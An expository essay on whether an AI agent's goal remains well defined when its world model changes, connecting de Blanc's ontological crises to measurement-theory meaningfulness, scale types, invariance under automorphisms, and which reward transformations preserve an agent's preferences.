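# Which goal specifications remain meaningful when an agent's internal representations change

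## What happens to a goal when the model it is written in changes?

An artificial agent chooses its actions using a model of its surroundings, and its designers often define its goal in the terms of that model. If learning then changes the model, those terms may no longer refer to anything in it. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In the agent's model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is a condition on how atoms move. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. Atoms are not basic objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all. The agent can now predict events in the region better, but it cannot tell which of the predicted states have the right temperature.

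De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is not well defined in its new model, and the agent cannot plan towards the goal until something repairs it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. People go through something similar, and the same change of outlook can preserve one goal but ruin another. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Pärnpuu adds that the former believer may go on helping the poor for other reasons. A wish to obey God's commandments, however, no longer refers to anything.

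### World models and the goals defined on them

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting.

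A narrower definition is more useful for asking about goals because it makes the states explicit. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

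The states, objects and variables in such a model make up the agent's ontology. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. In information systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, an ontology is an agreed set of labels and definitions, which software developers wanted partly because programmers' use of the same symbols drifted over time. An agent's ontology is different from its internal representation, the form in which a learned agent encodes its model. Two neural networks can both distinguish an open door from a closed one using quite different patterns of activation.

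Agents rarely observe the state directly. Their models explain observations using latent variables, which are not themselves observed. For example, a model might explain a thermometer reading by the motion of the gas. In many current systems, all the states are latent. The network compresses the history of observations and actions into an array of numbers and predicts how the array will change. No programmer has decided what any one number stands for.

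Goals enter as functions on states. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns numbers to single steps instead, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum $r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots$. For the temperature goal, a designer might set $U(s) = -|T(s) - 20|$, where $T(s)$ is a short program that computes the temperature in degrees from the speeds of the atoms in state $s$. This program works only if $s$ contains atoms it can identify. Both kinds of function take states as input, so if learning replaces the set of states, neither is defined on the new ones.

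De Blanc also points out that someone who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the ontology, which is likely if they designed it and much less likely if the agent learned it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) offers one way around this, which is to specify the objects that matter and match that specification to whatever fits it in the learned model. This works only if the learned model contains a match and still contains it after the model changes.

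### Why a learned agent's model changes

One could avoid the whole problem by fixing the model in advance. De Blanc dismisses this on the ground that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, and there is now some experimental support for a related claim. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, trained an agent that practises on imagined sequences of latent states and keeps correcting its world model with fresh experience. They then froze the world model after its initial fitting and let only the policy, the part that picks actions, go on learning. On two puzzle games the frozen version kept up early in training and then levelled off, while the full version continued to improve. Their explanation is that a better policy takes the agent into situations that the first model had hardly seen. (The frozen model could no longer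 correct its predictions at all, so the experiment does not isolate the value of new concepts.)

In this system, the game emits a reward, and the agent trains a predictor to estimate that reward from its latent states. During imagined practice the predictor is the agent's only goal, and the latent states it takes as input keep changing meaning as training continues. This causes no serious problem, because real rewards keep arriving and the agent refits the predictor to them. That remedy is available in a game, where a program computes the score, but it is less obviously available for goals about the wider world, where, as de Blanc objects, any reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the builders want.

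Language models' internal representations also change during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares saved copies of language models from different points in training. Some internal features that respond to particular tokens fade, and detectors for whole grammatical categories emerge and strengthen. Representations can also change while the weights stay fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) looks for directions in a model's activations that track properties such as factuality. It finds that information encoded as factual at the start of a conversation can be encoded as non-factual by the end, though the encoding of generic information mostly stays the same. A goal written as "move along this direction" would therefore have different effects at different points in the same conversation.

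Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online reference article, predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way to represent the objects in its goal long before it discovers new physics. That seems right given the evidence above, so the quantum example is a bit misleading about timing.

What about agents with no explicit world model, trained only to map situations to actions? Richens and colleagues proved that they do not escape if they are general enough. Their theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a success rate of at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. For any such agent one can recover the transition probabilities from its choices alone, with an error of at most

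$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Roughly: start with action $a$ and then, in 100 trials of some move, end up in state $s'$ at most $k$ times, or start with action $b$ and end up there more than $k$ times. The agent's first action reveals which half it treats as more likely. If its choice flips when $k$ is near 30, the probability is about 0.3. The guarantee is fairly strong even for mediocre agents: with $n = 101$ and half the best achievable success rate, it pins down a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1.

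The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, and it does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the full-state assumption and also allows agents that act at random, but notes that an agent whose goals concern only its observations need not know the underlying world. The most important limit here is that the recovered model uses the states in which the experimenter phrased the goals. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's real dynamics, not the subjective model the agent uses to act. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that a capable agent has a model, and that the model has to become more accurate as the agent improves, but it does not reveal the agent's own ontology, in which a goal would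 have to be expressed.

### Four kinds of change

Many revisions of a model don't affect the goal. If the agent learns that its heater is weaker than it thought, the probabilities change and the best action may change too, but the states are the same and $U$ still applies to each of them. Problems arise when the list of states changes, which can happen in four ways. Suppose a household robot has the goal of keeping the front door closed, and its model has two door states, closed (utility 1) and open (utility 0).

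A relabelling swaps the model's symbols but otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the robot's memory stored "closed" as 0 and "open" as 1, and an update reverses the code. The robot's predictions about the door stay the same, and if the update also rewrites the goal in the new code, so does its behaviour. If somebody copies the old goal across unchanged, the robot will work to keep the door open, because 0 now means "open".

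In a refinement, one old state becomes several. The robot notices that pushing a closed door sometimes opens it and sometimes does nothing, so it splits "closed" into "locked" and "closed but unlocked". *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for game-like puzzles that works in much the same way. In a deterministic environment, mixed results from what looks like the same action on the same kind of object indicate that the model is missing a distinction, so the agent revises its description of the state. The old utilities carry over easily, since both new states can inherit the utility of 1 from "closed". This preserves every comparison in the original goal, but it also makes a locked door and an unlocked one equally good, which the original goal didn't specify.

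Coarsening goes the other way and merges several states into one. Learned models do this all the time, since compression is much of their purpose, and they can overdo it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists among the open problems "latent-space collapse", in which distinct observations receive identical codes and critical information disappears. Suppose the robot's goal was to keep the door locked (locked 1, unlocked 0) and its new model knows only "closed". The natural repair is to average:

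$$U'(\text{closed}) = P(\text{locked} \mid \text{closed}) \cdot 1 + P(\text{unlocked} \mid \text{closed}) \cdot 0$$

If closed doors have been locked nine times out of ten, the merged state gets 0.9. Turning the key and merely pushing the door shut both lead to "closed", so both score 0.9, although turning the key scored higher under the old goal. Any other value for the merged state would also score them equally. A goal keeps all its old comparisons only if it gives the same value to all the states that the new model merges.

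Replacement leaves no state-by-state correspondence between the old and new models in either direction. Suppose the robot's new model has no doors, only estimates of the travel times between all points in the house. An open doorway with a box in it gives the same travel times as a closed door, and a closed door with a flap big enough for the robot gives the same times as an open one. Some old states therefore share a new description, while a single old state can correspond to many new ones. The move from atoms to quantum fields is also a replacement, at least until someone finds a way to translate between the two theories.

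*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes a related distinction in decision theory to Karni and Vierø, between refinement, where a person learns to tell apart cases within the same set of possibilities, and expansion, where the set itself grows. If the robot learns that doors can come off their hinges, its model expands. The old states keep their utilities, but the new state has not been assigned one. Expansion therefore affects a goal much as a small, local replacement would.

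### A changed verdict and no verdict

The robot that holds the door open because of a relabelling error still has a well-defined goal. It ranks its options in the wrong order, and nothing in its own workings indicates a fault.

The temperature program fails differently. Given a quantum state, it looks for atoms and finds none. Depending on details its designer might not have considered, it may then stop with an error or return a default value, such as zero, for every state. A constant is formally a valid utility function, but it makes all options tie, so it gives no guidance. The agent might still act, however. Arbital gives the example of an agent built to maximise diamond made of basic carbon atoms. Once the evidence favoured a world without such atoms, the agent would act on whatever small probability it still gave to a world that has them, because its goal would not distinguish between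 outcomes in the more likely worlds.

Redefining a term so that a goal applies again in a new model can also change what satisfies the goal. Physicists now define temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, rather than by the motion of its atoms. The two definitions agree for the air in a room. They can disagree for the nuclear spins in certain crystals, which can have a negative temperature for a while as the crystal around them stays at room temperature. An agent that adopted the modern definition could apply its goal again, but it would judge some crystals differently. The original instruction doesn't determine whether those new judgments are faithful to it.

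A fair test has to separate these effects from ordinary learning. It holds the agent's evidence fixed, changes only the description, and checks every pair of options that the goal used to rank. If every pair keeps its order, the goal has survived that change. If some pairs have switched, the goal now ranks them differently, and if some now tie or have no values, the goal no longer ranks them. De Blanc tried to build a procedure that would carry a given utility function over to a new model. A prior question, which needs no such procedure, is which goals keep the same ranking of options, and under which of the four kinds of change.

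## When does measurement theory call a statement meaningful?

Measurement theory deals with a simpler version of this problem, in which the objects stay the same and only the numbers assigned to them change. We learn nothing new about objects by switching their weights from pounds to kilograms. So if a claim is true in pounds and false in kilograms, it is partly about the unit. Turning this idea into a test first requires an account of what the numbers are for.

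### From things to numbers

The usual example is an equal-arm balance. Put object $x$ in one pan and $y$ in the other, and write $x \succsim y$ if the pan holding $y$ does not drop. Put both in the same pan and they count as one combined object, $x \circ y$. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, describe measuring mass as finding a positive number $\varphi(x)$ for every object such that

$$x \succsim y \iff \varphi(x) \ge \varphi(y), \qquad \varphi(x \circ y) = \varphi(x) + \varphi(y)$$

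The map $\varphi$ preserves the structure of the observations by giving heavier objects larger numbers and giving two objects put together the sum of their numbers. This makes the numbers useful. If three objects get 2, 3 and 4, we can tell that the first two together outweigh the third without putting them on the balance.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, set two tasks for anyone who wants to measure an attribute. One is to prove that a suitable map exists, which is not a formality. In rock, paper, scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so no assignment of numbers can give the larger number to the winner every time. For the balance, the mathematician Otto Hölder found conditions in 1901 that guarantee a map. The comparisons have to be transitive, adding objects to the pans must respect the order, and the grouping of objects within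 a pan must not matter. A combined object must outweigh each of its parts, and enough copies of a light object must eventually outweigh any heavy one. There also have to be enough objects: whenever $x$ outweighs $y$, something must exist that can join $y$ without outweighing $x$. (Hölder was repairing an attempt of 1887 by Hermann von Helmholtz. Robinson (1963), in *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements*, reports his argument that Helmholtz's axioms were too weak.)

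The other task is to determine how far the map is unique. Suppose $\varphi$ and $\psi$ both satisfy the two conditions above. For a reference object $u$, let $\psi(u) = a\,\varphi(u)$. An object that balances five copies of $u$ gets $5\varphi(u)$ from one map and $5a\,\varphi(u)$ from the other. Most objects won't balance a whole number of copies of $u$. But if ten copies of an object $y$ outweigh 34 copies of $u$ and not 35, then $\varphi(y)$ is between 3.4 and 3.5 times $\varphi(u)$, and $\psi(y)$ is between the same multiples of $\psi(u)$. Using more copies narrows this range as far as one likes, so $\psi(y) = a\,\varphi(y)$ for every object $y$. The balance therefore determines the numbers except for the factor $a$, which is the choice of unit.

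The admissible transformations of a scale are the changes that turn one acceptable assignment of numbers into another. For mass, these are multiplications by any positive constant.

### Scale types

Many attributes can't be combined the way weights can be combined in a pan. The physicist Norman Campbell concluded that psychologists could not really measure loudness, since nobody can combine two sensations as one combines two weights. Campbell sat on a British committee that debated the question for seven years. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, reports that its 19 members finished about as divided as they had started. He proposed that they stop arguing about addition and classify scales by which transformations leave the numbers usable as measurements.

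The admissible transformations of a scale depend on which relations its numbers have to preserve. Numbers on football shirts only have to tell players apart, so any one-to-one substitution is admissible. Mohs's scale of mineral hardness records which minerals scratch which, so only the order matters and any strictly increasing function is admissible. An ordinary thermometer also compares intervals, but its zero and the size of its degrees are both arbitrary, so $x \mapsto ax + b$ with $a > 0$ is admissible. Mass has a natural zero but an arbitrary unit, which allows only $x \mapsto ax$ with $a > 0$. Counting has a natural unit as well, so only the identity $x \mapsto x$ is admissible. Stevens at first classed counting as a ratio scale, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he later put scales with a natural unit in a separate class, which he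 called "absolute".

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | A statement that passes | A statement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (shirt numbers) | any one-to-one substitution | These two players have different numbers | This player's number is higher than that one's |
| Ordinal (Mohs hardness) | any strictly increasing function | Diamond is harder than apatite | Diamond is twice as hard as apatite |
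| Interval (Celsius, Fahrenheit) | $x \mapsto ax + b$, $a > 0$ | January was warmer on average than February | Today is twice as warm as yesterday |
| Ratio (mass) | $x \mapsto ax$, $a > 0$ | This can weighs twice as much as that one | This can weighs 2 |
| Absolute (counting) | $x \mapsto x$ only | Seven people are in the room | None, since the numbers cannot change |

Each set of transformations contains the ones below it, so a statement that is meaningful for one scale type is also meaningful for every type below it. Statements about ratios are not meaningful on Mohs's scale, for example, because squaring keeps the order of the minerals but turns diamond's 10 and apatite's 5 into 100 and 25, which changes their ratio from 2 to 4.

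Stevens mainly wanted to know which statistics a researcher may use. The case at the median stays at the median under any increasing function, but such a function can change which of two groups has the higher mean. Suppose one group answers a questionnaire item with 1 and 5, and another answers with 2 and 3. The means are 3 and 2.5. If the answers express only an order, the researcher can just as well recode 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 4, 5, 6, 7. The means are then 4 and 4.5, so the second group now has the higher mean. Expected utility is also an average, which is why decision theorists usually want utilities on at least an interval scale.

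Suppes and Zinnes insist that identifying a scale's type requires knowing not only the numbers but also what they measure and which relations they are meant to preserve. Marchant, in *Meaningless but useful information*, illustrates this with the claim that one can of corn is twice as tall as another. The claim is meaningless if height is rated on a five-point scale from short to long, but meaningful if it is measured by laying rods end to end. Rods can also be combined by setting them at right angles and taking the distance between their free ends, a procedure Marchant takes from Ellis (1966). The quantities that add under this procedure are the squares of ordinary lengths, so a can that is twice as tall by the end-to-end procedure is four times as tall by the right-angle one, even though both procedures give ratio scales. This makes the test hard to apply to a learned agent, because its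 numbers are easy to read off but the relations they preserve usually are not.

### Which sentences pass

Stevens's rule covered statistics. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness and Three-Valued Logic*, extended it to any statement that uses numerical quantities. In 1963, Suppes and Zinnes gave the definition that most later work builds on: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under the admissible transformations of every scale it mentions. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) trace the idea through later work by Luce, Falmagne, Narens and Roberts. From 1971, Krantz and colleagues worked out in detail which observable relations justify which type of scale.

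Suppes and Zinnes try the idea on four sentences that leave out their units:

1. Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839.
2. On July 3, 1814, Stendhal was 1.42 times as heavy as Jane Austen.
3. The ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's is 1.10.
4. The ratio of the difference between today's and yesterday's maximum to the difference between today's and tomorrow's will be 0.95.

The sentence about Stendhal alone is not meaningful. If he weighed 150 pounds, he weighed about 68 kilograms, so the sentence is true in one unit and false in the other. The comparison with Austen is meaningful because any change of unit multiplies both weights by the same factor $a$, which cancels. A false statement can also be meaningful, so the comparison would be meaningful even if Stendhal had been the lighter of the two.

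For the ratio of temperatures, suppose the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Their ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same days reach 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, and the ratio is 1.15. The sentence about differences does better. With 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit for yesterday, today and tomorrow, the ratio is 19/20, or 0.95. In Celsius the differences are about 10.6 and 11.1, and the ratio is again 0.95. This has to happen, because

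$$\frac{(a x_1 + b) - (a x_2 + b)}{(a x_2 + b) - (a x_3 + b)} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_2 - x_3}$$

The subtraction removes the arbitrary zero and the division removes the arbitrary unit.

Suppes and Zinnes apply the test for meaningfulness to whole statements, and reject the view that each scale allows some operations and forbids others. The claim that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's is meaningless, because it is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2 but false once every reading is lowered by 1. The claim that January had a higher mean temperature than February also involves adding temperatures, but it is meaningful because moving the zero shifts both means equally.

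"Stendhal weighed 150 pounds" also passes the test. Suppes and Zinnes point out that a chemist who reports a sample's weight as 1.679 grams is reporting the ratio of its weight to that of a standard gram weight, which someone has compared with the standard kilogram near Paris. Naming the unit therefore turns the statement into one about a ratio of weights, and such statements pass. They are more critical of a statement about a ratio of temperatures that specifies Fahrenheit, because although it is definitely true or false, it partly describes an arbitrary choice. Marchant is more lenient and calls such a statement useful, since everyone who knows the scale will agree on whether it is true.

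A formula can also remain meaningful if its constants change along with the scale. Suppes and Zinnes read $y = \alpha x$ as the claim that some number $\alpha$ makes the equation true of every object. If $x$ becomes $kx$ and $y$ becomes $my$, then $\alpha$ becomes $(m/k)\alpha$ and the law still holds. The constant in the temperature goal $-|T - 20|$ must also change with the scale. If the agent's thermometer switches to Fahrenheit and the 20 stays, the agent will try to hold the room at about −7°C. If the 20 becomes 68, every pair of options keeps its order, since the new values are 9/5 of the old ones. Mathematicians call something equivariant if it changes with the scale in this way.

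The definition needs slight tightening, because on two equally warm days "the ratio of the temperatures is 1.10" is false in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a statement shouldn't count as meaningful on those days only. In Robinson's account of the 1959 version, the truth value must therefore stay the same across scales for all possible measurements. Oddly, as Suppes himself noticed, a meaningful statement can still logically imply a meaningless one. "Stendhal weighed more than Austen" implies "Stendhal weighed more than Austen or Austen weighed 150", and if Stendhal was in fact lighter, the truth of the second statement depends on the unit.

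### Two judges

The examples so far change one scale at a time. Meaningfulness is harder to establish when a statement combines scales that can change independently. In a later article on meaningfulness, Narens and Luce consider two judges who each rate two contestants on their own ratio scale. Contestant A gets 2 from the first judge and 3 from the second, and contestant B gets 3 and 1. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5 against 2.

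Each judge's unit is arbitrary, so we can multiply the first judge's ratings by 10 and the second judge's by 2. A then has ratings of 20 and 6, with a mean of 13, and B has ratings of 30 and 2, with a mean of 16. B now ranks above A, although neither judge has changed their mind. The ranking by arithmetic mean is therefore meaningless here. It would be meaningful if the judges shared a unit, because both sets of ratings would then have to change by the same factor.

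The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ratings, avoids the problem. If the judges' units change by factors $r$ and $s$,

$$\sqrt{(r x_1)(s x_2)} = \sqrt{rs}\,\sqrt{x_1 x_2}$$

and the common factor $\sqrt{rs}$ cannot alter the order. A has about 2.4 to B's 1.7 before the change, and about 11.0 to 7.7 after it.

The test can rule out some ways of combining scores but may leave many others, so passing it doesn't show that the geometric mean is the right way to pick a winner. A rule that counts the first judge far more heavily, $x_1^{0.9}x_2^{0.1}$, also passes but picks B. The geometric mean also depends on each judge's scale having a real zero. If the ratings form only interval scales, we may add 10 to all of the second judge's ratings. A's product then rises from 6 to 26 and B's from 3 to 33, so B wins.

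### Symmetries instead of numbers

An agent's ontology is rarely just a list of numbers. It may contain doors, rooms and the relations between them, so the test has to work without a numerical scale. Felix Klein proposed a suitable version for geometry in the nineteenth century, characterising each kind of geometry by the transformations that leave its notions unchanged. *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986), the text of a 1966 lecture, illustrates this with ordinary Euclidean geometry, which studies the properties a figure keeps when it is moved or uniformly enlarged. A right-angled figure stays right-angled under these transformations, but its lengths can change. Tarski remarks that in this geometry one cannot even tell a centimetre from a yard.

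If transformations may also stretch space unevenly while keeping straight lines straight, any triangle can become any other, so "right-angled" is no longer preserved either. Conversely, if four points are named and must stay in place, the only transformation left is the one that moves nothing, so every notion is preserved. Naming the points amounts to introducing a coordinate system.

The same idea applies to any set of things with relations on it. An automorphism is a one-to-one map $\alpha$ of the set onto itself that preserves all those relations. A further relation $S$ is invariant if, for every automorphism $\alpha$,

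$$S(x_1, \dots, x_k) \iff S(\alpha(x_1), \dots, \alpha(x_k))$$

Suppose a household robot's model contains two doors that it cannot distinguish, because everything involving one door has a counterpart involving the other. Swapping the doors, and everything involving them with its counterpart, is an automorphism of the model. This swap leaves the goal "keep at least one door closed" unchanged, but it turns "keep door 1 closed, whatever happens to door 2" into a different goal. If there is a mat in front of only one door, the swap no longer preserves all the relations in the model, and "keep the door with the mat closed" counts as meaningful.

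The numerical test is closely related. If every object were replaced by one twice as heavy, every reading of the balance would stay the same, so the replacement is an automorphism. It changes the numbers exactly as halving the unit would. Narens (1981), in *On the Scales of Measurement*, used this connection to explain why so few scale types keep turning up, which Stevens had described but not explained. A structure is $n$-point homogeneous if, for any two sets of $n$ objects, some automorphism carries the first set to the second in the same order. It is $n$-point unique if an automorphism is completely determined by where it sends $n$ objects. Narens proved that a continuous ordered structure with both properties for the same $n$ above zero must have $n = 1$, which gives a ratio scale, or $n = 2$, which gives an interval scale. Choosing a gram takes one object, while setting up a Celsius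 scale takes two, freezing and boiling water.

More symmetry means fewer meaningful statements, because a meaningful statement must be invariant under every automorphism. If a structure has no relations, every reshuffling of its objects is an automorphism. Suppes (2006), in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, cites a theorem of Tarski and Givant that only four two-place relations are then invariant. A reshuffling can carry any pair of different objects to any other such pair, so an invariant relation must hold for all of these pairs or none. Likewise, it must hold between every object and itself or between no object and itself. The four possible relations are therefore the one that always holds, the one that never holds, "same" and "different".

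Roberts argues that one should consider endomorphisms as well as automorphisms. Endomorphisms are structure-preserving maps that may send two objects to the same object. This makes sense for measurement, where two objects often share a number. It also makes the test stricter, since every automorphism is an endomorphism.

Bonnay and Engström (2013) treat invariance and definability, or what one can say in a structure's own terms, as duals, with Klein's programme as the famous example. Definability always implies invariance, meaning that automorphisms preserve any relation that one can define from the structure's basic relations. Automorphisms preserve the basic relations by definition, and combining preserved relations with "and", "or" and "not" gives preserved relations. Adding "there is an object such that" or "for every object" also gives preserved relations, because an automorphism maps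 the whole set onto itself and so leaves no object out.

The converse can fail, because a notion can be invariant without being definable. In the natural numbers with their usual order, each number has a different number of predecessors, so the only automorphism is the one that changes nothing, and every set of numbers is invariant. But there are more sets of numbers than finite formulas to define them, so most of these sets have no definition. Suppes reports that Narens raised the same difficulty about axioms for comparing probabilities, some of which allow only the trivial symmetry. Everything then counts as invariant, and Narens concludes that the analysis has to include definability too. To show that a notion is not definable, Suppes recommends Padoa's method, which is to find two models of the theory that agree on all the other basic notions but differ on this one.

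A learned agent's detailed model of a real house probably has few exact symmetries. If it has none, every utility function on its states is invariant, including absurd ones. Requiring definability also helps little in a finite model, because a long enough formula can single out any state that no symmetry maps to a different one. The invariance test is therefore most useful when there is real freedom in how to describe the same situation.

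Measurement theorists have been fairly open about how little justification the criterion has. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that it may be necessary but not sufficient, because in classical mechanics one might also want the truth of a statement not to change under a switch to a steadily moving coordinate system. Narens and Luce cite Luce's 1978 result that the criterion generalises a familiar requirement in physics, that laws should not depend on the choice of units. But they admit that it is "by no means clear" when invariance is an adequate criterion, or what should replace it when it is not, and philosophers have raised similar doubts. The criterion seems much better justified for rejecting statements than for approving them. A statement that fails it is true under one description of a situation and false under another equally good one, but avoiding that fault is not enough to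 make a statement useful.

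## Which reward and utility statements survive a change of numbers?

Suppose a household robot distinguishes three states of the front door, and its designer gives them utilities of 1 for locked, 0.4 for closed but unlocked, and 0 for open. Replacing these numbers with 7, 4 and 2 would change neither the robot's ontology nor any of its choices. Before asking what happens to a goal when the states change, we need to know which changes to the numbers change the goal.

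### How far choices determine a utility function

Suppose the robot can choose between an unlocked door for certain and a gamble that gives a locked door with probability $p$ and an open one otherwise. On the first list, the gamble has expected utility $p$ and the unlocked door has utility $0.4$, so the robot is indifferent when $p = 0.4$. Any other utility function $V$ that describes the same choices must also give the two options equal expected utility at $p = 0.4$, so $V(\text{unlocked}) = 0.4\,V(\text{locked}) + 0.6\,V(\text{open})$.

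The argument works for any outcome $x$. Give the best outcome $b$ a utility of 1 and the worst outcome $w$ a utility of 0. Then $U(x)$ is simply the probability of $b$ at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and $x$, and every other function that fits the agent's choices has the form

$$V(x) = V(w) + [V(b) - V(w)]\,U(x)$$

In other words, $V$ is $U$ multiplied by a positive number $a$, plus a constant $c$. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Every such transformation also preserves the order of expected utilities, because it turns each $EU$ into $a \cdot EU + c$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 book on game theory. The result puts utility on an interval scale, like Celsius.

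"The robot prefers a locked door to an unlocked one" therefore passes the test. "A locked door is two and a half times as good as an unlocked one" fails, because it is only 1.75 times as good on the colleague's list. Ratios of differences pass, because on both lists going from open to unlocked gains 40% of what going from open to locked gains, which is the indifference probability again. An instruction to act only if the expected utility is positive fails because the zero is arbitrary, but one to act only if acting beats doing nothing passes.

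A change that merely keeps the order of the outcomes is not good enough for an agent that faces risk. Take the square roots of the first list, which gives 1, about 0.63 and 0. A gamble with an even chance of locked or open used to beat a door that was certainly unlocked, by 0.5 to 0.4. It now loses by 0.5 to 0.63. (An agent that always knew exactly what its actions would lead to would not notice the difference.)

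### Adding a constant to every step

The rule that adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged is easy to misapply when a goal sums numbers over several steps. Suppose a direct road has a toll of 5 and a detour uses three roads with tolls of 1 each. The detour is cheaper, at 3. If every toll rises by 2, the direct road costs 7 and the detour costs 9, so the direct road is now cheaper.

Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives a similar example about evacuation routes. A route of two roads with costs 2 and 4 is better than a direct road with cost 15. After the change $x \mapsto 3x + 100$, the totals are 218 and 145, so the direct road is better. If we multiply every road's cost by $a$ and add $c$, a route with $n$ roads and total cost $C$ has a new total of $aC + nc$, and the added amount $nc$ depends on the number of roads. "This is the shortest route" is therefore meaningful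 for distances, which have a natural zero, but not for costs measured only on an interval scale. Roberts points out that the shortest-route problem is a case of linear programming, which businesses use to set stock levels and assign workers, so supposedly optimal solutions to those problems can also depend on an arbitrary zero.

Adding a constant to a reward function can also change which behavior is best. A robot that gets −1 for every step until it reaches its charger will hurry. Adding 2 to each of these rewards gives it +1 per step, so it gets the most total reward by never arriving.

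Some problems are much less sensitive to a change of numbers. Suppose a flood threatens a road network, and the authorities want to keep open the cheapest set of roads that still connects every town. This is the minimum spanning tree problem. Kruskal's algorithm solves it by going through the roads from cheapest to most expensive and accepting each one unless it would complete a loop with those already accepted. The algorithm compares costs but never adds them. As Roberts explains, any strictly increasing change of the costs therefore leaves the solution the same, so the statement that a tree is minimal is meaningful even on an ordinal scale.

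However, the ranking of the other trees can change even when the best tree stays the same. Suppose two roads join towns A and B, with costs of 1 and 4, and two join B and C, with costs of 2 and 6. The best tree uses the roads that cost 1 and 2. Among the others, the pair that costs 4 and 2 is better than the pair that costs 1 and 6, because it totals 6 rather than 7. If the 4 rises to 5.5, the order of the four roads and the best tree stay the same, but these totals become 7.5 and 7, so the two pairs switch places. A change can therefore reorder some of a goal's options without affecting the best one, and an agent that can always get the best option would behave the same before and after.

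Pekec (1995), in *Optimization under Ordinal Scales*, generalises the result about trees. If the items are only ranked and a meaningful optimum exists, a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available item at each step as Kruskal's does, will find it for a wide range of objectives. Many goals that extend over time fall outside this result, because they require the agent to weigh a loss now against several small gains later, and a ranking of the individual steps can't settle that.

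### What data determine about a reward

Researchers often infer a reward function from data instead of writing one down. The usual set-up adds a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. It also lets the reward depend on the state $s'$ in which an action ends. The return of a course of action is

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

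Skalse and colleagues ask how much unlimited data of a given kind would reveal about $R$. They treat a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. Two reward functions belong to the same group if $f$ gives the same data for both, and the division of all reward functions into such groups is the invariance partition of $f$. Anything one might want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions in each state), is another function $g$ with its own partition. They write $f \le g$ if

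$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

so that every group of $f$ lies inside a group of $g$. The data are then sufficient for computing $g$, even if they leave the reward itself ambiguous.

This is close to the test from measurement theory, with data in place of the balance. The data source determines which changes of the reward are admissible, and a question about the reward is meaningful, relative to that source, if its answer is the same for every reward function in a group. In this order, anything computed from $f$ is at least as ambiguous as $f$, so if a table of action values is too ambiguous for some purpose, any policy derived from the table is too.

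Two kinds of change matter most. The first is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Pick any function $\Phi$ on states, called a potential, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and give the hall a potential of 10 and every other room 0. The robot then gets an extra $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ when it enters the hall and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, the loss discounted to the moment of entry is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the two cancel. Over a whole course of action, all the intermediate terms cancel, and the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the robot started. Since the robot can't change where it started, its ranking of policies stays the same. Someone who inspected the new reward function might well wrongly conclude that the robot likes halls.

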